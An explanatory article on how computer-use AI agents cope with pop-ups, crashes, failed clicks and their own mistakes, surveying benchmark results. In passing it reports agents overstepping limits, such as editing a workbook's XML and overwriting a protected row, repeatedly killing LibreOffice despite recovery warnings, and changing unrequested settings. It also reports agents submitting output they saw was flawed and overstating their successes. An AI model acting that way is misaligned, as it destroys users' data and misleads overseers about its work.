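# How computer-use agents handle unexpected dialogs and failed steps

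## How computer-use agents work and how their runs go wrong

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a computer's programs or websites as a user would. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as to file an expense claim, and the agent reads the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard, and sometimes the command line, to submit the claim. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples. A run can go wrong because the agent makes a mistake or because of something it did not cause, such as a permission dialog, an expired login or a crash. Recovery means noticing the problem, dealing with it and still finishing the task.

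### Observing and acting

Nearly all computer-use agents run the same cycle. Software around the model takes a screenshot, sometimes adding a text description of the elements on the screen. The model takes this and the instruction as input and outputs an action, such as a click at a pair of coordinates. The software executes the action and takes another screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the run reaches its step limit.

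Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, put this in the standard notation for intelligent agents. At time t the computer is in a state sₜ, and the agent receives an observation oₜ. The policy π is the model that chooses the next action, and in its simplest form it draws that action from a distribution that depends on the observation and the instruction i:

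aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, i)

In practice the policy also needs a memory of earlier observations, since the agent may have to enter a price from one page into a form on another. The record of one run, (o₀, a₀), (o₁, a₁) and so on, is its trajectory. Grounding is finding the screen position of the element the agent intends to use. A model can correctly choose to press "Submit" but fail at grounding and click just beside the button.

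The observation oₜ contains far less than the state sₜ. A screenshot may show only the program in the foreground, while the state includes every running process, the unsaved document behind the window and a row just added to a database. Files, databases, settings and accounts make up the persistent state, which keeps the effect of an action after the screen has changed. Two computers with identical screens can therefore differ in whether an order went through. If an agent clicks "Buy" and sees no change, the click may have missed, the site may be slow, or the purchase may already be complete. The agent should click again if the first click missed, but doing so after a completed purchase places a second order.

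The agent's view of the screen can also be out of date. Sager and colleagues found that researchers commonly assume nothing changes between actions, and therefore capture the screen only after the agent has acted. Real programs change in the meantime, for instance when an email arrives. Some agents check the screen even less often. In the experiments of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks from the research group XLANG Lab, Claude Opus 4.8 could send several tool calls at once, and averaged about 482 calls in 103 turns, or nearly five per turn. If a dialog opens after the first call in a batch, the remaining clicks may land on a screen the model has not seen.

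### Scripts with handlers written in advance

Companies automated on-screen work long before language models could do it. In robotic process automation, a developer writes a fixed workflow, such as copying invoices from emails into an accounting program, and a software robot repeats it. Pop-ups and crashes interrupt these scripts too, and their developers have an established way of handling them.

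A typical step identifies an element by its attributes, such as the button labelled "Save" in the window "Invoice", and sets a timeout of, say, thirty seconds. If the button appears in that time, the script clicks it. If not, the step raises an exception, and a handler that the developer wrote beforehand takes over. The handler might close a known pop-up, wait and retry a few times, or restart the program and begin the invoice again. When the retries run out, the script marks the invoice as failed, queues it for a person and moves on to the next one. Developers usually have the script retry after technical faults, such as a slow server, but not after faults in the work itself. An invoice without an order number goes straight to the queue because retrying won't supply the number.

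All of this depends on somebody having foreseen the condition. Suppose an update to the accounting program adds a dialog asking which tax region applies. The script waits for "Save", times out, retries, times out again and sends every invoice of the day to the queue. That failure is at least visible. It is worse if the update keeps the expected field but changes its meaning. The script then types the net amount where the gross amount belongs, and no exception occurs because nobody wrote a check for it.

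An agent can read the tax dialog and choose an answer, which is the main reason to prefer it to a script here. But an agent that misunderstands the dialog can answer it wrongly and carry on for another two hundred steps, whereas a script that can't handle the dialog times out and leaves the job in a queue. Developers can add timeouts and checks to an agent too, but these also catch only the problems the developers foresaw.

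### Interruptions and own errors

An interruption is an event that the agent did not cause and that blocks or diverts the task. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent has to choose a suite on a hotel-booking site while a promotional pop-up drifts across the page. People close the pop-up easily, but the agent misses the close button even though it is plainly visible in the screenshot. The pop-up moves while the model works out where to click, so the click lands where the button used to be.

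Some errors come from the agent's own decisions or actions. In another task in the benchmark, the agent has to add approved purchases to a workbook as new rows. GPT-5.5 skipped the spreadsheet program and edited the XML file underneath the workbook. The computer carried out the edit as instructed, which overwrote a protected row.

The difference between interruptions and the agent's own errors matters for recovery because an interruption usually blocks the task and is visible in the next screenshot. An agent's own error can stay hidden for a long time, since the screen may look normal and the history may list the step as done. An interruption can also lead to an error. In another *OSWorld 2.0* run, an agent met an unexpected prompt, repeatedly killed the office program LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about document recovery. Any work lost after that would have been the agent's doing.

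### Small error rates over long tasks

Even a small error rate per step makes long tasks likely to fail. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and the task needs all n steps, the whole run succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 30-step run succeeds about 74% of the time, and a 318-step run about 4% of the time. Both lengths are realistic, since runs on the original OSWorld benchmark take about 30 steps and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls on *OSWorld 2.0*.

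If the agent catches and repairs a share r of its failed steps, the chance that a step fails and stays failed drops to (1 − p)(1 − r), where p is the chance that a step succeeds. With p at 99% and r at 80%, that chance is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, so the chance of getting through 318 steps with no unrepaired failure is 0.998³¹⁸, or about 53%.

| Share of failed steps repaired | Success over 30 steps | Success over 318 steps |
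|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 4% |
| 50% | 86% | 20% |
| 80% | 94% | 53% |
| 95% | 99% | 85% |

Repairing 80% of failures therefore improves an agent's results as much as making 80% fewer mistakes. The benefit is barely noticeable on short tasks, which may be one reason recovery drew little attention while benchmarks were short.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, that steps fail independently of one another and that repairs require no extra work. These assumptions don't hold for real errors. An agent that misreads a budget at step 12 uses the wrong figure at steps 40, 90 and 200, even though each of those later clicks works. Repairs are not independent either, because the agent checks its work while still holding the false belief that caused the mistake. An average repair rate of 80% could easily combine errors that the agent nearly always catches with others that it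 never catches.

Failures also cluster by task, so a given agent succeeds almost every time on some tasks and almost never on others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results from repeated runs of the same OSWorld tasks. The agent framework Agent S3, with GPT-5 as its model, succeeded in 57.6% of single runs and completed 45.4% of tasks in all of three runs. If every task had had the same 57.6% chance on each run, only 19% would have been completed all three times. Over ten runs, the agent completed about 78% of tasks at least once and about 36% every time. With equal chances, it would have completed practically every task at least once and fewer than 1% all ten times.

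Some runs go wrong at the start, when the agent misreads its instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make the success criteria explicit, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. A misread instruction is a single error that spoils everything after it, so failures of this kind can't be treated as the result of 318 independent chances of error.

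The simple formula also fails to predict the benchmark scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the original OSWorld's short tasks, which would imply a 99.4% success rate per step over 30 steps. At that rate, it should complete about 32% of *OSWorld 2.0* tasks when it makes 190 separate calls, and about 6% when it makes 482 calls in batches. It actually completed 18.5% and 20.6%, respectively. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to go wrong, though agents clearly do worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed any that take a person more than 163 minutes.

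*OSWorld 2.0* classified the actions of five models and found that recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of each model's actions. The same analysis found agents that noticed a problem in their output and submitted it anyway. For those models, it is harder to believe that the share is low because they need few actions to fix a mistake, as a good agent might.

### How capable the agents are

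The original OSWorld has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, and a program checks the final state of each. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that the best model scored 12.24% in the first evaluation, while people scored 72.36%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* copies the official results for the benchmark's revised version. By August 2026, it listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best complete agent system at 90.2%. Both scores are higher than the human score from the first evaluation, on tasks that take a person about two minutes.

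OSWorld scores only partly measure skill with a graphical interface. The research group Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the intended clicking in another 30%. About 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid.

*OSWorld 2.0* is much closer to office work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files a reimbursement claim and has to follow a tutorial, match receipts to bank charges, find an employee's details in an earlier report, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints. Full completion requires passing all of them, while the partial score gives credit for the share passed, so a claim with one wrong account code can get a high partial score but zero for full completion.

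In June 2026 the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum thinking and batched calls, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, with a partial score of 54.8%. As of December 2026, the top entry on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard is Claude Opus 5, with 44.3% fully completed and a partial score of 77.7%. The completion rate has more than doubled in under half a year. The size of the gain is less certain, because the leaderboard also lists another Opus 5 run at the same maximum effort with 31.4%. Differences between benchmark releases may explain the gap between the two runs. Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, notes that the June and August releases differ in tasks and grading, and that some companies test only on a subset that runs offline.

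The newest models are even harder to compare. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports 89.3% for that model, but this is a partial score on the offline set of a later version, OSWorld 2.1. GPT-6 Astra gets 79.5% in the same comparison, but OpenAI reported 72.6% for it on *OSWorld 2.0*, so the two versions are not interchangeable.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Test and source |
|---|---|---|---|
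| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | top entry, Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | second maximum-effort run, Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release with modified tasks and grading, Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | August release, offline subset, OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not given | 89.3% | OSWorld 2.1, offline set, Anthropic |

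GPT-6.2 Astra is not listed on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. The closest available comparison is Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, where GPT-6.2 Astra passes 47.5% and Fable 5.2 passes 46.9%. But only about a third of the test's public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, so the result is weak evidence of how either model handles dialogs and misplaced clicks.

A score for the end result also doesn't show how the agent got there. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each, with each subgoal depending on the ones before it, and had people label the agents' trajectories step by step. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Even in some runs where it completed every subgoal, it took irrelevant actions, sometimes for more than 50 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge of the trajectories,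 recognised completed subgoals almost as well as people did (94.3 against 97.6 on a 100-point scale) but was far worse at recognising impossible ones (61.9 against 91.6), a difficulty that bears directly on recovery. For example, a menu option that doesn't turn up may be missing, or it may be in an unopened submenu.

People disagree about whether all this means computer use is solved, and most of those arguing have a commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as more capable and faster than GPT-5.6 Sol, taking roughly 40 minutes per *OSWorld 2.0* task instead of 75. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that *OSWorld 2.0* scores would climb as scores on the original had. Steelman Labs, which is building a rival kind of agent with a separate component for controlling the mouse and keyboard, called larger models and more tokens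 a dead end in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026).

Clark's prediction has held up better so far. The scores that Steelman Labs cited in July, 20.6% on *OSWorld 2.0* and 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam, are well below the current ones, even allowing for changed versions. Steelman Labs' other argument is less outdated. It observed that agents often succeed by avoiding the interface, and claimed that they got through most *OSWorld 2.0* tasks this way. The benchmark's own count is lower, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. Such successes may satisfy a user who only wants the task done, but they provide little evidence about recovery. On the hotel task with the drifting pop-up, GPT-5.5 read the site's source code, found the internal address that accepts reservations and sent the booking there directly, so it never had to close the pop-up.

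## Dialogs, crashes and other interruptions from outside

GPT-5.5 got past the drifting pop-up on the hotel site by finding another way to send the booking. Agents often can't work around an interruption like that. When a program crashes, someone has to reopen it, and when a site requires a password, the agent has to have it. An agent that handles one of these situations well can fail at the other, so it makes sense to sort interruptions by the response they require.

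### What an interruption requires

An agent can close an advertisement that covers a page with one click and then continue the task. If a page is still loading, the agent has to wait, and if a click had no effect, it has to click again. A permission dialog requires a choice that affects what happens next. An update prompt can lead the agent to install the update, after which it has to return to the task. After a crash, the agent has to restart the program and work out which of its earlier steps were lost. Some obstacles require something only the user has, such as a password or a code on the user's phone.

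Two sets of test cases together cover most of this range. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) identifies seven kinds of anomaly in recordings of people using websites and Windows programs. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides interruptions on Android phones into five categories. Neither paper sorts its cases by the required response, so the placement below relies on the examples they give.

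| What the agent has to do | Anomalies from Yang and colleagues | Categories from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss it | advertisement | system resource (low battery, overheating); UX disruption (feedback forms) |
| Wait or try again | page loading, action failure, network disconnection | system network (lost Wi-Fi) |
| Answer a choice | cookie consent | permission control |
| Complete a detour and return | none | permission control after "Accept"; UX disruption (an update prompt with no "Close" button) |
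| Restart a program | none | app malfunction (crashes, freezes) |
| Obtain something from the user | login page, captcha | none |

The same event can belong in different rows depending on the details. If the connection drops for a few seconds, the agent only has to wait. If somebody has switched off the Wi-Fi, the agent has to turn it back on in the settings, and if the computer has moved to a new network, the agent needs the password from the user. A cookie banner disappears whichever button the agent presses, but the choice affects the user's privacy, and the agent might not be authorized to accept on the user's behalf.

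### Why ordinary benchmarks miss interruptions

A typical benchmark resets the computer to the same starting state before each run. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed how predictable this makes the tests. They saved one successful run per task from a strong model and combined the recordings into a script of about one megabyte that repeats the clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.6% and the script made from its runs scored 71.1%. On the 96 of 201 tasks in the phone benchmark MobileWorld that the researchers' test setup could run reliably, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.7% and the script made from its runs scored 41.5%.

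A recording can beat the model that made it because it keeps only the successes. Suppose a model completes a task with probability p in a single run. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the computer behaves identically every time, a script that replays the clicks from one successful run will succeed again. A model with a 50% chance of success per run has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs, so three runs give an 87.5% chance of producing a working script. Averaged over all tasks, this chance is the model's Pass@k, the share of tasks it completes in at least one of k runs. By this reasoning, replaying recordings from Agent S3's ten runs would score about 78% on OSWorld, well above its average for single runs.

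A script that replays a model's recorded actions can't close a dialog that wasn't there during the recording. If pop-ups appeared at unpredictable moments during OSWorld tasks, the script would click on the wrong things and score much lower. Since it did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, unpredictable events must be rare in the benchmark, and a high OSWorld score is very little evidence of how well an agent copes with them. This doesn't mean that Claude Opus 4.6 ignores the screen or has memorised the tasks, since the script works only because the model solved each task first.

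D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld to defeat such recordings. It is a set of 15 Android apps whose data, colour theme and starting screen vary between runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.7% there and its recordings scored 6.9%, succeeding only on simple tasks such as logging out, where the button never moves. Changing a single factor also shifted the success rates of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro by roughly 9 to 21 percentage points on average. Pierluca D'Oro, the lead researcher, said in a talk, written up as AI Engineer's *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), that benchmark designers rarely vary even the starting state. DigiWorld still doesn't test interruptions, because it varies only the starting conditions and doesn't intervene during the run.

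### Tests on recorded screenshots

The simplest way to test how a model handles interruptions is to show it screenshots of them. Yang and colleagues' dataset contains 5,318 tasks from 392 websites and desktop programs, and 200 of the tasks include an anomaly. Volunteers did their usual tasks while a robotic process automation tool recorded screenshots and clicks. A language model then drafted a description of each task, and human annotators corrected the drafts.

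In the test, the model receives the task description, the current screenshot and its earlier predictions, and predicts the next action and its location on the screen. A task counts as complete only if every action and every location matches the recording. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained specifically to operate interfaces, completed 21.61% of 302 ordinary tasks and 4.73% of 197 abnormal ones. CogAgent-9B, another specialised model, completed 14.38% of the ordinary tasks and 2.14% of the abnormal ones.

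GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed none of the abnormal tasks, but they completed at most 1.32% of the ordinary ones, so the anomalies could hardly have lowered their completion rates. Their main weakness was grounding. GPT-4o predicted the right action in 56% of ordinary steps and 55% of abnormal ones, but found the right place on the screen only about 2% of the time in both.

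UI-TARS failed in a way typical of specialised models when a login page appeared during a task on the Chinese classifieds site 58.com. It didn't report the page and instead predicted a click on "58.com", which on the real site would have led back to the login page in an endless loop.

The test shows that UI-TARS rarely produced the expected sequence of actions, but the fall from 21.61% to 4.73% doesn't measure how often an interruption would have stopped it. The next screenshot always comes from the recording, whatever the agent just did, so an agent that presses the wrong button never sees the result and cannot correct it. The scoring also accepts only one sequence of actions. In the reference answers, the agent must first report every anomaly to a person, even an advertisement, which it should then close. Taken literally, this means an agent that simply closes the advertisement and finishes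 the task has failed. The ordinary and abnormal tasks also differ, so some of the gap may come from one set being harder.

### Dialogs that have consequences

Chen and colleagues' software runs 152 tasks in eight real Android apps, including the map app Amap and the shopping app JD.com. It interrupts the agent while it works, and the agent's responses affect what happens next.

Suppose the agent is planning a route in Amap. Before each action, the software takes a screenshot and reads the file in which Android lists the elements on the screen. One of its rules has four keywords, "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine", and a threshold of 75%. When at least three of these words appear in the file, the agent has presumably reached the navigation page, and the software displays a dialog asking for permission to use the phone's location. The agent then receives a new screenshot and element list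 that both include the dialog.

Pressing "Accept" opens the phone's settings, where the agent has to enable the permission before returning to Amap and resuming the route. Pressing "Deny" closes Amap, because in this scenario the app can't work without the location. Neither button leads directly back to the previous screen, so an agent that has learned to dismiss pop-ups and carry on will end up on an unexpected screen.

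After each action, the software checks the element list for the condition that marks success, such as a button that now reads "Liked". The agent may take detours and make mistakes as long as it reaches that condition, but it fails if it declares the task finished too early.

To separate robustness from general ability, Chen and colleagues calculate a robust success rate, which counts only the tasks that the agent can do when nothing disturbs it:

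robust success rate = (tasks completed both without and with the interruption) / (tasks completed without the interruption)

| Model | Success without interruptions | Success with interruptions | Robust success rate | Tasks completed only with the interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.26% | 68.42% | 73.77% | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 69.08% | 60.53% | 66.67% | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.08% | 46.05% | 53.33% | 14 |
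| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.66% | 39.47% | 48.05% | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.87% | 26.97% | 39.56% | 5 |

The average drop is 17.5 percentage points. The last column isn't in the published table but can be calculated from the other three. Gemini completed 122 of the 152 tasks without interruptions and 104 with them. Its robust success rate of 73.77% means that it completed 90 of those 122 tasks again when interrupted, so the other 14 successes came on tasks it had failed without interruptions.

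An interruption can hardly make a task easier, so most of those 14 successes must come from the same random variation between runs that makes agents unreliable on OSWorld. Gemini would probably also have failed some of its 32 lost tasks in a second run without interruptions. The robust success rate attributes all of these losses to the interruptions, which makes the agents look more fragile than they are. GPT-4o lost 35 tasks and gained 22, so most of its apparent fragility could be noise. AgentCPM-GUI-8B lost 55 and gained only 5, so the interruptions clearly caused its losses. Running every task twice without interruptions would have shown how much of each loss was ordinary variation.

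The scores also depend on the element list, which gave the agents the exact coordinates of buttons. With screenshots alone, Gemini's success rate fell to 45.33% without interruptions and 41.33% with them. Losing the list lowered Gemini's success rate more than the interruptions did, which matters for desktop agents that have only the screenshot.

### Detours and crashes

Gemini and GPT-4o had a robust success rate of 100% on permission dialogs. These dialogs account for only 14 tasks, or 9.2% of the benchmark, while network problems and battery or temperature warnings make up 71%. The score still suggests that these models can take extra steps to deal with an interruption, at least when those steps are as familiar as enabling a permission.

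Smaller models mostly avoided detours when they could. When an update prompt offered "Install Now" and "Close", for example, they usually chose "Close". Chen and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only the harder button was available. The robust success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 96.15% with both buttons to 41.27%, and that of AgentCPM-GUI-8B fell from 82.35% to 9.30%. The two-button rates were far above the models' overall rates of 53.33% and 39.56%. Dialogs that were easy to dismiss seem to have lowered their success rates very little, and most of their failures seem to have come from other interruptions.

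Both models can recognise a dialog and press a button, but they have no way to keep track of the original task while doing something else. A test in which every dialog offers a "Close" button would not detect this problem.

A crash can also erase work that the agent's history lists as done. In one of the runs, GPT-4o had typed a search term when the app crashed. It recognised the crash, reopened the app and returned to the search page. Then it pressed the search button without typing the term again. The search field contained a suggestion from the app, but GPT-4o relied on its history, which showed that it had already typed the term.

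The search term was held only in the running app's memory, so it was lost in the crash, whereas a saved file would have survived. GPT-4o handled the visible part of the crash correctly but failed to account for its effects. After a restart, an agent has to review its earlier steps and work out which results were saved.

### Disturbances on the desktop

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds each of nine disturbances to each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, which gives 3,321 test cases. Researchers can adjust details such as the text of a pop-up or the step at which it appears. Five disturbances change what the agent sees: pop-ups, a different screen resolution, marks like those of a screensaver, subtitles from a video or music program, and overlapping windows. Two interfere during the run, when a stray click opens a menu or something minimises the program. The last two are present from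 the start and consist of a lost network connection and a request to verify the user's identity.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B was the strongest existing model in the test. The table compares it with AgentHijack-Agent, which Sun and colleagues built on top of it.

| Condition | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AgentHijack-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 24.21% | 27.80% |
| Pop-ups | 10.28% | 21.51% |
| Changed resolution | 11.69% | 12.53% |
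| Marks on the screen | 23.31% | 27.28% |
| Subtitles | 22.75% | 26.45% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.25% | 21.17% |
| Stray click | 22.54% | 24.37% |
| Minimised program | 20.84% | 24.51% |
| Lost network | 22.02% | 23.09% |
| Identity check | 10.48% | 20.15% |

Pop-ups, a changed resolution and identity checks each cut UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate by more than half, while marks, subtitles and stray clicks had little effect. Losing the network also did little harm, probably because many OSWorld tasks use office programs that work offline.

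In the failed runs, UI-TARS clicked on pop-ups even when the button it needed was in plain view. While it was creating a Python file, a stray click opened the Help menu, and it focused on the menu and left the file unfinished. When something else closed or hid a window, UI-TARS attributed the change to its own previous action. It kept trying until the run ended when there was no network connection or when it couldn't answer a password request.

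The results for general models are much less informative. Without any disturbance, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 8.11% of the tasks, GPT-4o 5.38% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4.23%, so their completion rates could not fall much. The runs also ended after at most 15 steps, although an OSWorld run usually takes about 30, so the agents had hardly any steps to spare for an interruption. These figures don't show how much a pop-up would lower the completion rates of the far stronger models of late 2026.

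### An agent with a separate observer

AgentHijack-Agent has two parts. One chooses the actions, and the other, which Sun and colleagues call the onlooker, watches the screen. In the standard version, both parts use the same fine-tuned copy of UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

They trained the model by having it attempt each task several times under different disturbances. A successful attempt earns a reward of 1, a failed one 0, and output in the wrong format costs a penalty of 1. The training method compares each attempt with the others in its group:

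advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the reward of the attempt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one of four attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 1.7 and that of each failed attempt is about −0.6. Training then makes the actions from the successful attempt more likely and those from the failed attempts less likely. If all four attempts fail, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from comparing them. This happens often with a model that completes a quarter of its tasks, so the software saves earlier successes and substitutes one for a failed attempt when a whole group fails.

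The onlooker addresses the confusion about who did what. After each step, it writes a short description of what changed on the screen, and the acting model reads a history of these descriptions instead of a bare list of its own actions. When a stray click opens the Help menu, the history can record that a menu opened unexpectedly, which can prompt the acting model to close it and go back to the file. Before the run begins, the onlooker also compares the screen with a list of known faults and requests a reset of the computer if it finds one.

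The new agent improves on UI-TARS, but most of its gain under disturbance comes from pop-ups and identity checks. The published averages, 18.74% for UI-TARS and 22.89% for the new agent, include the undisturbed condition. Over the nine disturbances alone, the averages are 18.1% and 22.3%. On the seven disturbances other than pop-ups and identity checks, the new agent gained an average of 2.4 points, less than the 3.6 points it gained with no disturbance. Apart from those two cases, training seems to have made the agent somewhat better in general without making it especially resistant to interruptions.

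The gain on identity checks probably comes largely from the reset, which makes the check disappear on a test machine. A user's computer can't be reset this way, so the agent would have to ask the user. Sun and colleagues also drew the 128 training tasks from the same benchmark, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with its programs and disturbances. Larger models did better as onlookers, so the division of labour is more promising than the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model suggest.

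### Pages that fail to load

On the web, many interruptions come from the connection or the server. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tests agents on these using a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the website. The proxy decrypts the traffic, delays a page or replaces it with an error message, and re-encrypts the result. Neither the agent nor the website needs any changes, so the method works with existing benchmarks. The proxy imitates temporary faults, which a person would usually deal with by refreshing the page.

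The researchers tested GPT-4o in three agents, each on a different benchmark. They then repeated the tests with an added instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error. The table gives the success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, with the instruction to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% (12.6) | 3.7% (3.2) | 7.1% (6.4) |
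| REAL | 17.0% (18.6) | 4.5% (6.3) | 3.6% (19.0) |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% (17.1) | 2.0% (24.4) | 41.0% (18.0) |

Agents with similar scores failed in quite different ways, as their step counts show. On WebArena, the agent typically declared the task impossible after about three steps. The WebVoyager agent, whose software sends it to Google when a page fails, continued for 24 steps without making progress. A single instruction to refresh the page instead of going to Google restored nearly all of the WebVoyager agent's performance. On REAL, the same instruction made the agent persist for 19 steps but didn't improve its success rate.

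GPT-4o's training surely covered what refreshing a page does, but on WebVoyager the model apparently didn't refresh without being prompted. A reminder in the prompt is a simple fix for that, but the failures on REAL need a different one. Results for server errors were similar on WebArena and REAL, where the reminder raised success from 5.3% to 9.0% and from 7.1% to 8.9%, respectively.

Kara and colleagues also delayed the scripts that make a page work, so some images or buttons were missing or did nothing when clicked. No error message appears, so the agent has to notice that the page is incomplete. On the 112 REAL tasks, GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 37 times. GPT-OSS-20B, which reads only text and so couldn't see the gaps, reloaded pages 15 times.

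### Pop-ups and failed clicks with newer models

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 149 tasks across ten generated websites. It ran every task undisturbed and under six kinds of disturbance. In one, pop-ups with varying texts and buttons interrupt the work. In another, each click or text entry has a 35% chance of doing nothing. Scores are the share of checkpoints passed, with average steps again in brackets.

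| | Undisturbed | Pop-ups | Failing actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4% (48.6) | 50.3% (65.9) | 54.0% (54.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3% (49.5) | 49.0% (67.1) | 51.3% (56.2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5% (66.4) | 39.8% (78.1) | 45.5% (72.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (66.2) | 42.3% (80.5) | 47.7% (71.5) |
| People | 100% (7.0) | 100% (9.7) | 100% (10.3) |

If 35% of actions fail and a person repeats each failed action until it works, a 7-step task should take about 10.8 steps (7 / 0.65). People took 10.3, which is close to that, so they evidently noticed each failed click and clicked again.

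Even without interruptions, the agents needed around 50 to 66 steps for tasks that people finished in 7. With pop-ups they averaged about 80 steps, and Bai and colleagues stopped every run at 100, so many runs must have reached the limit. Some checkpoints may have been lost only because the agent ran out of steps, and a more efficient agent might lose much less from the same pop-ups. GPT-5.2 lost 15.7 points from pop-ups, more than the 11.1 points lost by the older o4-mini.

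Kara and colleagues found that agents typically handle a harmless pop-up with a close button correctly, which seems to contradict both this result and the collapse of UI-TARS on the desktop. The kind of pop-up probably explains much of the difference. The pop-ups in Kara and colleagues' tests had an obvious close button, and the agents also received a text version of the page. UI-TARS had to find the button in a screenshot, and Bai and colleagues used pop-ups that each worked differently. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer than every model in these tests and may do much better on ordinary pop-ups. But the drifting pop-up in *OSWorld 2.0* suggests that even a strong model can fail on an awkward one.

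Scores fell most when Bai and colleagues changed some buttons so that a single click only selected them and a double click activated them. The average score across all eight models fell to 26.2%, or to 31.3% when the page explained the new rule. Without the explanation, GPT-5.2 used an average of almost 96 of the 100 steps allowed per task. Agents overestimated their success even on undisturbed pages, but they did so more under the changed click rules, claiming up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had.

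## The agent's own mistakes and how long they stay hidden

Unlike most interruptions, an agent's own error may not show on the screen, and the agent can build on it for dozens of steps before anything looks wrong.

### Four kinds of error

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on long office tasks on a simulated computer with up to 17 applications, such as email, banking and shopping. Graduate students then labeled the mistake behind each of 619 failed runs. The labels fall into four groups.

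A planning error is a wrong choice of what to do. One task asked for the wage on the most recent tax return already filed. The open model EvoCUA-32B had access to the 2024 and 2023 returns but opened the one for 2023.

A perception error occurs when an agent misreads the screen or its own progress. In one task, EvoCUA-32B counted nine award categories in a document that listed ten, and ordered nine trophies.

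An execution error is a failure to carry out a sound decision. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, another open model, typed a post for a networking site while the text box wasn't selected, so the text went into the browser's search bar. It then typed the post again in the same way.

A termination error is a wrong decision about when to stop. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to keep a website from opening when the browser started. It changed the right setting, but then kept changing others. When the agent OpenCUA took over the run, it also removed Bing from the list of search engines.

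| Kind of error | Share of the 619 failures | Forms it took |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 21.2% | invented data (9.1%), wrong period or records (8.1%), misunderstood goal (3.9%) |
| Perception | 36.1% | actions without effect (12.6%), misjudged progress (9.7%), misread state (8.0%), misread detail (5.8%) |
| Execution | 19.1% | wrong button or menu (7.3%), grounding failure (6.0%), wrong text or parameter (5.8%) |
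| Termination | 23.5% | ran out of steps (12.7%), stopped too early (10.8%) |

Planning and perception together account for 57.3% of the failures when actions without effect count as perception errors. Hu and colleagues classify them this way, presumably because the agent should have seen that nothing changed, but the choice is debatable. In one such run, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B clicked the same spot on an order page more than sixty times without placing the order. If actions without effect count as execution errors instead, the combined share of planning and perception falls to 44.7% and execution rises to 31.7%. Running out of steps is also more an outcome than a mistake, since something else must have used up the steps.

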